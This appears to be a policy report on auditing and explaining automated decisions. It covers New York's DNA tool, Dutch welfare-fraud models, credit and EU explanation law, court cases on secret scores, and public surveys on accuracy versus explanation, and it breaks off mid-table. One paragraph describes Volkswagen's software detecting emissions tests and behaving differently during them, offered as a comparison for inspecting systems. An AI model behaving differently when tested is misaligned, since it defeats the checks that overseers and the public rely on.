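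A gun that several people have handled may carry a mixture of their DNA. In 2010 New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, which runs the city's crime laboratory, developed the Forensic Statistical Tool to interpret such mixtures. The tool calculates a likelihood ratio, the probability of the DNA results if a suspect contributed to the mixture divided by their probability if he didn't. In one of the cases covered by *People v. Thompson*, a 2019 opinion by Judge Mark Dwyer available on FindLaw, the tool calculated that the mixture on a handgun was about 21,800 times more likely if it came from Marcus Thompson and two unknown people than if it came from three unknown people.

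The laboratory first tested the tool on 439 DNA mixtures with known contributors, and a state commission approved it for casework. Soon after the laboratory began using the tool in 2011, staff found a problem, took it offline and rewrote parts of the program. Route Fifty's *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence* (2017), a republished ProPublica article, reports that the laboratory did a "performance check" on the new version but didn't repeat the full validation or tell the commission. The laboratory used the tool in about 1,350 cases over five and a half years and refused to give defence lawyers the code, which it called proprietary.

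In 2016 a federal judge ordered the laboratory to let defence experts examine the code. The experts found an undisclosed step. The tool was supposed to calculate a ratio for each of 15 positions in the genome and multiply the ratios together. But it ignored any position where the genetic variants found in the sample together had a frequency above 97% in any of four population groups, as Buckleton and Curran (2020) explain in *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software*.

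Ignoring a position has the same effect as giving it a ratio of 1. Suppose the other 14 ratios multiply to 40, and the ignored position would have had a ratio of 0.2 because it pointed away from the suspect. With all 15 positions, the result would be 8, which is "limited" support for the prosecution on the laboratory's scale. The jury would instead hear 40, which is "moderate" support. If the ignored position had pointed towards the suspect, dropping it would have helped him.

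In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019), Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues ran the program on the laboratory's 439 mixtures both with and without the step. The step dropped data in 104 of them. They then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them, for a total of 28,000 comparisons.

| Compared with | Comparisons | Verbal label changed |
|---|---|---|
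| People whose DNA was in the mixture | 1,245 | 36 (2.9%) |
| People whose DNA was not in the mixture | 28,000 | 115 (0.4%) |

Overall, dropping data pushed the results for non-contributors towards false inclusion. But only about five results changed from a correct exclusion to a false inclusion, and about as many changed the other way. Matthews and colleagues call the number of affected samples modest. They include defence lawyers and one of the experts who had criticised the code, so they had little reason to understate it.

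Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the model in *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool* and also found that dropping a position could help or harm the suspect. In mixtures from three people, it helped him on average if the position showed six variants and harmed him if it showed five.

Eugene Lien, the laboratory's assistant director, said in an affidavit that the change didn't affect the program's methodology, so the laboratory didn't have to submit it to the commission. The laboratory also dismissed the defence expert's criticisms as cosmetic and maintained that its calculations were reliable. The figures partly support its position, because the average effect seems small. But a small average doesn't help a suspect whose result went from 8 to 40 and who had no way of finding out.

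People still argue about whether reading the code was necessary. In a 2021 brief about another DNA program, two New Jersey prosecutors argued that testing had revealed the hidden step and that the code merely confirmed it (Suarez and Elson, in *State's Brief and Appendix in Support of Motion for Reconsideration*). Matthews and colleagues credit the code review. Buckleton, Bright and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing*, support the prosecutors' general point, reporting that the errors they know of in such programs were found through testing or use and then located in the code. That pattern may be due as much to limited access as to the method used, because outsiders can't find errors by reading code that laboratories and companies won't show them.

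A tester needed a copy of the program to run, and the laboratory had also refused to provide one. In 2011 its own staff could have run the 439 mixtures through the old and new versions and compared the results, which would have revealed the change without anyone else reading the code. A cryptographic commitment to the approved version, of the kind Kroll and colleagues propose, would at least have let a court discover that the program had changed.

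Testing also has a limit specific to likelihood ratios. Matthews and colleagues point out that nobody knows the correct ratio, even for a mixture made in a laboratory. A tester can check only whether people who didn't contribute reach a ratio of 1,000 or more at most once in 1,000 comparisons on average, as they should if the ratios are right. With 28,000 comparisons she can check this reasonably well. But in another of the cases before Judge Dwyer, the ratio was about 172 million. To check that, she would need hundreds of millions of comparisons and would have to invent most of the people from assumptions about how common each variant is. For numbers this large, the court also has to judge the method and whether the program follows it.

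The laboratory replaced the tool with a commercial program, STRmix, in January 2017, nine months before the judge made the code public. According to Suarez and Elson, it switched to keep up with FBI standards and was still using the old tool in 2021 for new comparisons in old cases. Judge Dwyer excluded the old tool's results in 2015 and 2017 but acknowledged that most other New York trial judges disagreed. The state's DNA subcommittee found no merit in defence lawyers' complaints about the laboratory's science, the state inspector general declined to investigate, and a federal appeals court upheld the use of the old tool's results in 2020. Inspection showed that the laboratory had changed the old tool without telling its regulator, but the regulator and most courts imposed few consequences.

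Matthews and colleagues found no evidence that the laboratory had set out to disadvantage defendants. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a clearer example of what code can reveal about intent, although their software was conventional and not AI. The cars passed official emissions tests in the laboratory, but researchers at West Virginia University found far more pollution when they measured the exhaust on the road. Regulators pressed the company until it admitted in 2015 that its software detected the tests. The extra pollution alone could have been the result of an engineering mistake, but instructions to behave differently during an official test are much harder to explain innocently. A neural network's weights would rarely be such good evidence of intent, because nobody writes them by hand.

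### Welfare fraud in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The city suspended it after criticism, including a report by its own audit office. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED later obtained the model and the data behind it, and published their analysis in 2023.

The model used 315 facts about each person, including age, sex, command of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions. A reader could object to some of these from the list alone. But the model combined hundreds of decision trees, so no one could tell how much a fact mattered by reading the model. The journalists ran the model on different profiles, compared the scores, and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could increase a person's score.

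Rotterdam could have run the same comparisons at any time, but outsiders had lacked a copy of the model. This case therefore supports black-box access more than it supports reading a model's internals. The training data revealed a problem that queries couldn't. Because the data came from past investigations, a model could look accurate on them while repeating a bias in whom officials had chosen to investigate, as with arrest records.

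Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. It designed its Smart Check model to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described the project in 2025, with the city's cooperation. Amsterdam chose a readable model, developed from the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, and limited it to 15 facts. The city left out sex and nationality, consulted outside experts and tested for bias before using the model on new applications.

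An early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The city changed the weight of different cases in the training data, and the gap shrank. In a 2023 pilot on real applications, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city dropped the project.

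Amsterdam still had to pilot its model on new applications and count the mistakes, even though the model was open to inspection. Anyone who examined it could see how each fact affected the score, but not who would apply next or how many of those people it would wrongly flag. The earlier bias tests couldn't show this either, because they used past cases. Hospitals likewise had to test Epic's sepsis alarm on their own patients.

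Openness also didn't persuade the people who would be subject to the model. The city consulted its Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, and the council opposed the project. Its members could understand what the model did and still think the city shouldn't score people who ask for help. To answer them, the city needed to justify the policy, and a readable formula couldn't do that. Openness was still valuable because critics could object before the launch, and officials had promised enough in public that they could hardly ignore a bad result.

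### Which systems people open

Most of these inspections began with a suspicion. Defence lawyers had spent years challenging the DNA tool before a judge let their experts see the code. Rotterdam had already suspended its model when the journalists published their analysis, and DeGrave and colleagues knew that the published X-ray models had learned from mismatched sources. The pneumonia project was different because its researchers had trained readable models as part of their comparison, but it became a standard example only because they found the strange asthma rule.

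These cases can't show how often a system that passes its tests has a fault that only inspection would reveal. Suppose that courts and journalists open 20 suspicious systems out of 1,000 in use and find such a fault in 12. They would get the same result whether none of the other 980 systems had such a fault, which would make the overall rate 1.2%, or 100 of them did, which would make it 11.2%.

The bias could also make systems look better than they are. Rotterdam and Amsterdam gave journalists an unusual amount to examine, while an authority that refuses every request may have a worse model and never appear in an article. A fault that causes no visible harm may never make anyone suspicious enough to look.

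To estimate how many systems pass a behavioural audit despite having a serious fault, a regulator could have experts open 100 randomly chosen systems that passed. If four had such a fault, she could be 95% confident that the true share was between about 1% and 10%. Before deciding whether to inspect every system or just improve the audits, she should also ask the auditors whether a better test would have caught each fault.

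## Legal practice: where the law asks for results and where it asks for reasons

A regulator who finds a fault in a system can act only if the fault breaks a law, and laws differ in what the regulator has to prove. Under some laws, bad results are enough, while others require a company to tell people why it turned them down, even when the decision was correct.

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) describes three tools for holding people to account for AI systems. An explanation shows how much a particular fact influenced a particular decision. Empirical evidence measures how a system performs overall, such as whether it approves more loans for men than for women when other factors are the same. A theoretical guarantee is a proof that a system follows a certain procedure, like the proofs that Kroll and colleagues want lenders to provide.

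Guarantees work only for the rare problems that someone can state exactly, and empirical evidence can't establish whether a particular refusal was a mistake. Explanations take time and money, and a developer who has to explain every output may choose a less accurate system. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that people therefore demand an explanation only if the decision affected someone else, somebody could use the explanation to get compensation or change later decisions, and there is some reason to suspect a mistake. For example, a surgeon who postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon owes an explanation, but a gambler who wins at roulette doesn't owe the casino one, because the casino could do nothing with it.

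In most American civil cases, the person complaining has to produce some evidence of wrongdoing before the other side must answer. That requirement suits a lawsuit better than a loan refusal. If a credit bureau has lost the record of an applicant's car loan, she has no reason to suspect the error until the lender tells her that her credit history is too short. American credit law lets her learn the lender's reasons without first suspecting that anything is wrong.

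A court can often get the explanation it needs without knowing much about how the system works inside. To find out whether race changed a loan decision, an expert can resubmit the application with only the race altered. If the decision changes, Doshi-Velez and colleagues would accept that as a legally sufficient explanation. They recommend that, for now, the law require explanations of AI decisions wherever it would require them of a person, so that nobody can use a program to avoid accountability.

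The expert's test works only if the lender kept the application and the version of the model that judged it. Unlike a loan officer, who may remember her reasons a year later, a program stores only what its designers set it to store. The test also misses a model that infers race from address or shopping habits. To check for that, the lender has to know its applicants' race, which American rules mostly forbid it to ask about outside mortgages. The EU has made such checks easier. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a new law, the AI Omnibus, lets the makers and users of any AI system process sensitive personal data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases.

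### Laws that judge results

Under strict liability, a company has to pay for an injury it causes even if it was careful and meant well. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of American product law, under which someone hurt by a badly designed product can get compensation without showing how the manufacturer arrived at the design. Suppose the software in an insulin pump gives an overdose to about five of the pump's 500,000 users. The injured patients need evidence that the pump caused the overdose, but the company can't defend itself by proving that its engineers had sensible reasons for the design.

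Many American courts call a design defective only if a safer one was reasonably available, so an injured patient may need an engineer to explain what the company should have done differently. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, makes the patient's case easier. A court can presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence, or if a defect is likely but the product's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, which means opacity can count against the company. The directive covers only injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help someone unfairly refused a mortgage.

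The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges medical AI mainly by its performance, before most patients encounter it. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without needing a doctor to interpret them. In a trial at ten primary care sites, the program detected more than mild disease in about 87% of the patients who had it and correctly cleared about 90% of the others.

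That is close to the prospective trial London recommends, but it is unusual. Most AI devices reach the American market because the company shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Eric Wu and co-authors reviewed public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020, and for 126 of them found only tests on data that had already been collected.

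A developer can sometimes avoid FDA review by offering reasons instead. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors doesn't count as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images can't use this exemption. The exemption relies on doctors to reject bad recommendations when they can see the basis for them. It is doubtful that they will, since participants in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments caught fewer of a model's large mistakes when they could see its calculation.

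Discrimination law can also start from results. In the 1960s, Duke Power, an American electricity company, required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements kept out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company couldn't show that the requirements were related to ability to do the work. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the company even though nobody had proved that it meant to discriminate. Lawyers call this kind of unequal effect from a neutral rule "disparate impact".

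In an employment case of this kind, a worker first uses statistics to show that a practice has an unequal effect. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer shows this, the worker can win by identifying a less discriminatory practice that would serve the same purpose but that the employer refuses to adopt. So the case begins with a behavioural audit, but the employer may lose if it can't justify the practice.

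The worker normally has to say which particular practice caused the harm. This could be impossible with an opaque hiring model, but Congress allows a court to treat a decision-making process as a single practice if nobody can separate its elements. An employer that can't say which facts drive its model may therefore have to justify the whole model.

### Disparate impact in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing disparate impact cases. In April 2025, an executive order from President Trump directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had handled Kyle Behm's complaint about personality tests, later gave its staff until the end of September 2025 to close pending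 complaints based only on disparate impact.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) also changed the rules for lenders. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids them to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics, and since 1977 the regulation implementing it had referred to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. In April 2026 the Bureau removed those references and added a sentence saying the Act does not provide for such a test, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

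The Bureau set the rule to take effect on 21 July 2026. Four plaintiffs sued on 27 May, arguing that the Bureau had exceeded its authority (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). They didn't ask for a preliminary injunction to block the rule before it took effect, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, are companies that help lenders look for discrimination in their credit models. Both have a commercial interest in the outcome, because a lender that no longer fears a disparate-impact claim has less reason to pay for an audit.

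Disparate impact still has legal force outside the agencies. Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. For other kinds of credit, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that it remains unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau. So someone refused a mortgage because of a proxy for race still has a fairly clear route to court, but someone refused a credit card for the same reason may not.

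Private plaintiffs can still sue over hiring software. Derek Mobley has sued Workday for discrimination, alleging that its screening tools helped reject him for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed his claim of disparate impact on older applicants to go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join.

But private lawsuits are a poor substitute for a regulator that looks for faults, because a refused applicant who suspects a pattern has to pay a lawyer and persuade a judge to order the lender to hand over its records.

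### Laws that require reasons

A person refused credit in the United States still has a right to reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must send an adverse-action notice with its specific main reasons or a statement that the applicant can request them. It can't just say that her score was too low. The reasons must be the ones it actually used, even if she can't see how they relate to repayment, but the lender doesn't have to explain why they count against her. In this report's terms, she is entitled to some of the internal reasons but not to a justification.

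It can be hard to say which reason was the main one, even when the formula is simple. The applicant who scored 36 when she needed 40 got 24 points for income and 12 for credit history. The official commentary on the regulation lets a lender compare her points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed or for all applicants. Suppose the averages are as follows.

| | Her points | People who just passed | All applicants |
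|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 24 | 25 | 30 |
| Credit history | 12 | 15 | 10 |

Compared with people who barely passed, a rejected applicant is three points lower on credit history and one point lower on income, so the lender would tell her that her credit history is too short. Compared with all applicants, she is above average on credit history but six points below average on income, so the lender would tell her that she earns too little. Both notices would be lawful, but they would lead her to change different things.

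In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the CFPB stated that lenders may not use a model, however complex, if they can't give the specific reasons for a refusal. It also warned them against choosing the nearest item on a standard checklist when that item doesn't reflect the real reason. The Bureau has withdrawn much of its older guidance since 2025, so applicants shouldn't count on the Bureau to press these points. But the duty itself comes from the Act and the regulation, which the circulars only interpreted. None of the three main changes that Husch Blackwell lists in the 2026 rule concerns notices of refusal.

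These changes leave American credit applicants with a right to reasons but much less protection against discrimination that can be detected only by comparing many decisions.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" if a decision that significantly affects them is based solely on automated processing. Lawyers disputed for years whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

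The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had used an automated assessment to conclude that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. It said trade secrets prevented it from telling her more. An Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in 2019, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already told her enough.

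She took the city to court. The Vienna court's expert thought Dun & Bradstreet should give her the data it had used, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert thought it should also give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice of the European Union defined the right differently, as a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, in terms she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand them. A company can't refuse to give an explanation on the grounds that its model is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would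 have changed the result, which is much like the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. If the score that Dun & Bradstreet sent her differed from the one it had actually used, the company also has to explain the difference.

A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets has to give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court rejected an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. This arrangement is sensible because the customer gets information she can use, and the authority or court can check it against the model. But it is slow, and this customer still didn't have her explanation more than five years after she won her original case.

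Douglas (2025) argues in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* that a right to explanation is feasible only if the model is interpretable, because post-hoc methods only approximate a complex model. He would therefore limit fully automated decisions to interpretable models. This is a good objection to a list of factors from a tool such as LIME. It is weaker against the counterfactuals that the Court would accept, because a lender can run its real model on a changed application and report the result. The applicant's remaining worry is that the lender will choose which changes to report.

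The GDPR right doesn't cover every decision that involves a score. If a loan officer considers the score along with other information and decides for herself, the decision may not be solely automated. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to help in such cases. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, explains that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation.

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can ask an organisation that used an AI system in a decision affecting her to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when the organisation used the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes most credit scoring and hiring software. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental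 rights.

| Right | When it applies | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse-action notice | An American lender refuses credit | The main reasons, but not why they count |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision significantly affects someone | How the company used her data to reach the result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Someone uses a listed high-risk system to make a significant decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

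It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. It postponed most duties for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. But the final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) postpones only three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Provisions that the Omnibus didn't postpone apply from 2 August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

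On the plainest reading, the right already applies. A bank could argue that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which anyone can read. The text supports both arguments, and a court may have to choose between them.

Under the amended Act, the rules apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the Chapter III date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduces a credit model in November 2027 and never redesigns it might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR could still require one. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

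### Two secret scores in American courts

Two American cases from 2016 and 2017 show how differently judges can treat secrecy. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors had linked him to a drive-by shooting, which he denied taking part in. The COMPAS tool rated him high-risk, and the judge referred to the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because the tool's maker kept the formula secret.

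In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled against Loomis because he could check the questionnaire answers and criminal record behind his COMPAS score, and because the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court allowed judges to keep considering COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports containing a score to include warnings for judges that the formula was secret, that the score described groups rather than individuals, and that researchers had questioned COMPAS's treatment of minority offenders in some studies.

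These warnings are of limited use. A judge who learns that the tool may overstate the risk for some groups can't tell whether it does so for the defendant in front of her. She also can't easily know what sentence she would have chosen without seeing the words "high risk". Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem.

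In Houston, the school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that estimates how much each teacher improves pupils' test results. The district used low scores as grounds for dismissing teachers. SAS kept the calculation secret, so teachers couldn't check their scores. The district admitted that scores could be wrong, but it wouldn't promptly correct a single teacher's score because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed other teachers' scores too.

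In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge rejected the teachers' claim that the scores were so unreliable that using them was irrational. But he let them go to trial on their claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure, because they had no meaningful way to check scores that could get them dismissed. He added that SAS could keep its secrets, because the right remedy would be to stop the district from using the scores this way. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

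The teachers therefore made progress on the entitlement question after losing on the detection question. They didn't have to prove that any score was wrong.

Loomis, who faced prison, got less protection than teachers who faced dismissal. That seems odd, but the cases differ in how much the person could check and how much the score seemed to matter. Loomis could read the answers the program had used, and his judge said that other facts supported the sentence. The Houston teachers couldn't reproduce their scores, and a low score could be the main evidence against them. *Loomis* also carries more legal weight. It binds Wisconsin's lower courts, while the Houston judge only let a claim continue, and the case settled before a higher court reviewed his reasoning.

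### What the pattern can and can't settle

Lawmakers and judges tend to rely on results when they can measure the harm and don't need to explain each decision. Examples include injuries from a pump, missed cases of eye disease and rejection rates for a job. Lawmakers and judges tend to require reasons when an institution has power over a particular person and that person has some right to respond. An applicant can correct her credit file, and a teacher can contest her dismissal, only if they know what the decision relied on.

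There are many exceptions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that an American judge has to explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can challenge it, but nobody can make a jury explain its verdict. Defenders of this rule say that juries might give in to public pressure if they had to justify themselves, and that endless challenges would slow down the courts. Those may be good reasons for protecting juries, but they don't show that a convicted defendant has any less interest in knowing the reasons for the verdict.

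Legal requirements also change when nobody's moral position has changed. Before 1969, American couples could divorce only if one of them proved wrongdoing by the other. Every state now lets them divorce without that proof, and people regard the old rule as an intrusion. In credit, the Bureau reversed its reading of the same Act in April 2026, but a refused applicant had as strong a moral complaint about a proxy for race in May as in March. Similarly, an applicant's need for an explanation under European law doesn't depend on whether a loan officer glanced at the score before pressing "refuse".

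Existing law is better evidence of what is practical. American lenders have given applicants reasons for refusals since the 1970s and still lend to millions of people, so it is hard to argue that doing so costs too much. But that experience comes mostly from simple scorecards. A lender that switches to a complex model may find it much harder to give accurate reasons, and will have to decide whether more accurate predictions are worth the trouble.

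## Surveys and citizens' juries: what people want from automated decisions

Researchers have asked several thousand people to choose between accurate predictions and clear reasons in automated decisions, mostly about hospitals and job applications. The answers depend a great deal on the decision and on the options the researchers offered.

People like explanations when they don't have to give up anything to get them. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans rated how important it was for various AI systems to be explainable, even if they performed accurately, from 1 ("not at all important") to 5 ("extremely important"). The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and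 2 for organising pictures. Some participants read about systems that made decisions, and others about systems that only made recommendations to a person. The two groups' ratings did not clearly differ, although European law treats these cases very differently.

In larger samples that matched the American and British populations, the average rating was about 3.7. Ratings were about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and about 0.6 points higher for uses that allocate something scarce. Because uses such as parole and photo albums differ in many other ways, Nussberger and colleagues also varied the stakes and scarcity within the same story. In one story, an AI system decides who gets a flu vaccine, and the flu is either mild or deadly and the vaccine either plentiful or scarce. Across five such stories, high stakes raised the rated importance of an explanation by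 0.85 points and scarcity by 0.49.

The researchers then asked 1,344 Americans to trade explanations against accuracy, using a slider that ran from a completely accurate but unexplainable system to a completely explainable but "not at all accurate" one. On average, people leaned towards accuracy, and they leaned further when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. So people were most willing to give up explanations in the cases where they had said explanations mattered most. These answers are consistent, because someone facing a deadly flu has more reason to want both accuracy and an explanation, and may want accuracy more.

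The lean towards accuracy was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers vary). The slider was also biased towards accuracy, because a system that is never right is useless however well it explains itself. An applicant might move the slider towards accuracy for that reason and still prefer a credit model that explains its decisions and is right 88% of the time to one that doesn't explain them and is right 90%.

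### Two juries and four decisions

Most people answer a survey in minutes, without having thought about the subject before. A citizens' jury gives a small group of ordinary people several days to hear and question experts and discuss the issue before voting. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two such juries, which met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, who each received £500 for the five days. The organisers chose them from 451 applicants to resemble the English population in age, sex, ethnicity, education and employment, and to reflect the range of public opinion about automated decisions.

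The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants and dealing with minor offenders. The Jefferson Center, an American organisation whose staff led the sessions, describes the last use as a choice between charging someone and offering a rehabilitation programme. For each use, the jurors voted for one of three systems. The first explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. The second was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation. The third was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation.

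| Votes out of 36 | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors mostly talked about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One wrote that without an accurate diagnosis there would be no basis for treatment or aftercare. Another compared a transplant to the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". The witnesses had told the jurors that stroke patients don't usually ask how doctors made the diagnosis. These votes fit London's argument that accuracy should come first in medicine, though some jurors asked who would be responsible if a wrong diagnosis killed someone.

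Jurors thought accuracy was less important in recruitment because they doubted that a job had a single best candidate. They also thought a rejected applicant could use an explanation to do better next time. In the criminal justice case, they thought reasons could help an offender change and let officers discuss the decision with him. Some doubted that a program could judge anyone's potential to reoffend, or thought the data were too subjective for accuracy to mean much. The minority who preferred the most accurate system argued that it would protect the public and remove the bias of individual officers.

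Other research with the public has found similar distinctions. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute (2023), a British research body, people consider how mechanical or subjective a decision is, how serious its consequences are, whether there will be another chance, and whether the information would help someone act. A mortgage refusal is like the recruitment case in most of these ways, because the applicant can try again and might do better if she knew what counted against her.

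The jurors may have been responding to more than the decisions. In the medical cases, they heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supports stroke survivors. In the other two, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. The two juries also disagreed about recruitment: 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle system, while the Manchester jurors split evenly among all three.

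The jurors also had to accept the accuracy figures they were given. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, helped fund the juries. The ICO and Alan Turing Institute (2019) acknowledged that stressing the systems' accuracy but not its limitations may have led jurors to trust the systems and think too little about what explanations were for. A juror who had just heard about the pneumonia model's asthma rule might have voted differently.

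The ballot was also based on the assumption that a better explanation means lower accuracy, which is often untrue, as the comparisons of readable and complex models showed. If a hospital has a readable model that diagnoses strokes just as well, the 31 votes for the unexplained system are no reason to choose the opaque one.

### Why other patients put explanations first

In medicine, surveys that describe whole systems, instead of asking people to choose between accuracy and explanation, have found nearly the opposite. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) asked 1,027 Danes to make 12 choices each between hypothetical hospital systems, and used their answers to estimate how much each feature mattered. Having a doctor responsible for the decision received 46.8% of the total weight, explanation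 27.3%, testing for discrimination 14.8% and performance only 6.6%.

The Danish figure for performance is so low partly because every system on offer was at least as good as a doctor. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to choose between hypothetical visits about a rash, and included systems that were worse than a doctor. People were 19 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI was as good as a general practitioner than if it was worse. Being better than a specialist added only another 13 points. So patients seem to care a great deal about whether a system is good enough, and less about how much better it is.

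This doesn't fully explain the juries' votes. The middle system in the stroke case already matched a human expert, and 31 of 36 jurors still gave up its partial explanation for more accuracy. Jurors had also been told that they couldn't have both the highest accuracy and the fullest explanation, whereas the Danes could often pick a system that performed well and was explainable. A stroke is an emergency in which the patient can do little with an explanation, while the Danish survey covered diagnosis and treatment in general.

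The Danes set a demanding standard for explanations. An explanation as good as a doctor's improved a system's score by 1.94 compared with no explanation, while a worse one improved it by only 0.57. A hospital that gave vague reasons would therefore satisfy few of the people who want reasons. The Danes' standard is close to the human standard of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues defend.

Later surveys also found strong demand for explanations in medicine. Toh, Chan and colleagues put the Danish questions to 596 people in Singapore for *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025), and explanation received 27.7% of the weight. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) describes a dermatology survey in which 41.6% of patients said they would not rely on an AI system if neither they nor the clinician could trace its decisions.

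### Would testing or an appeal be enough?

The best recent evidence on alternatives to explanation comes from recruitment. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers which of two hiring systems they would rather have evaluate them. Each person made eight choices. The researchers randomly varied six features of the systems to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

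| Change to the system | Increase in the chance of being picked |
|---|---|
| A human decides after the AI makes suggestions | 28.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 points |
| A human decides among those who pass the AI's screening | 25.7 points |
| A human reviews the application again after a rejection | 15.6 points |
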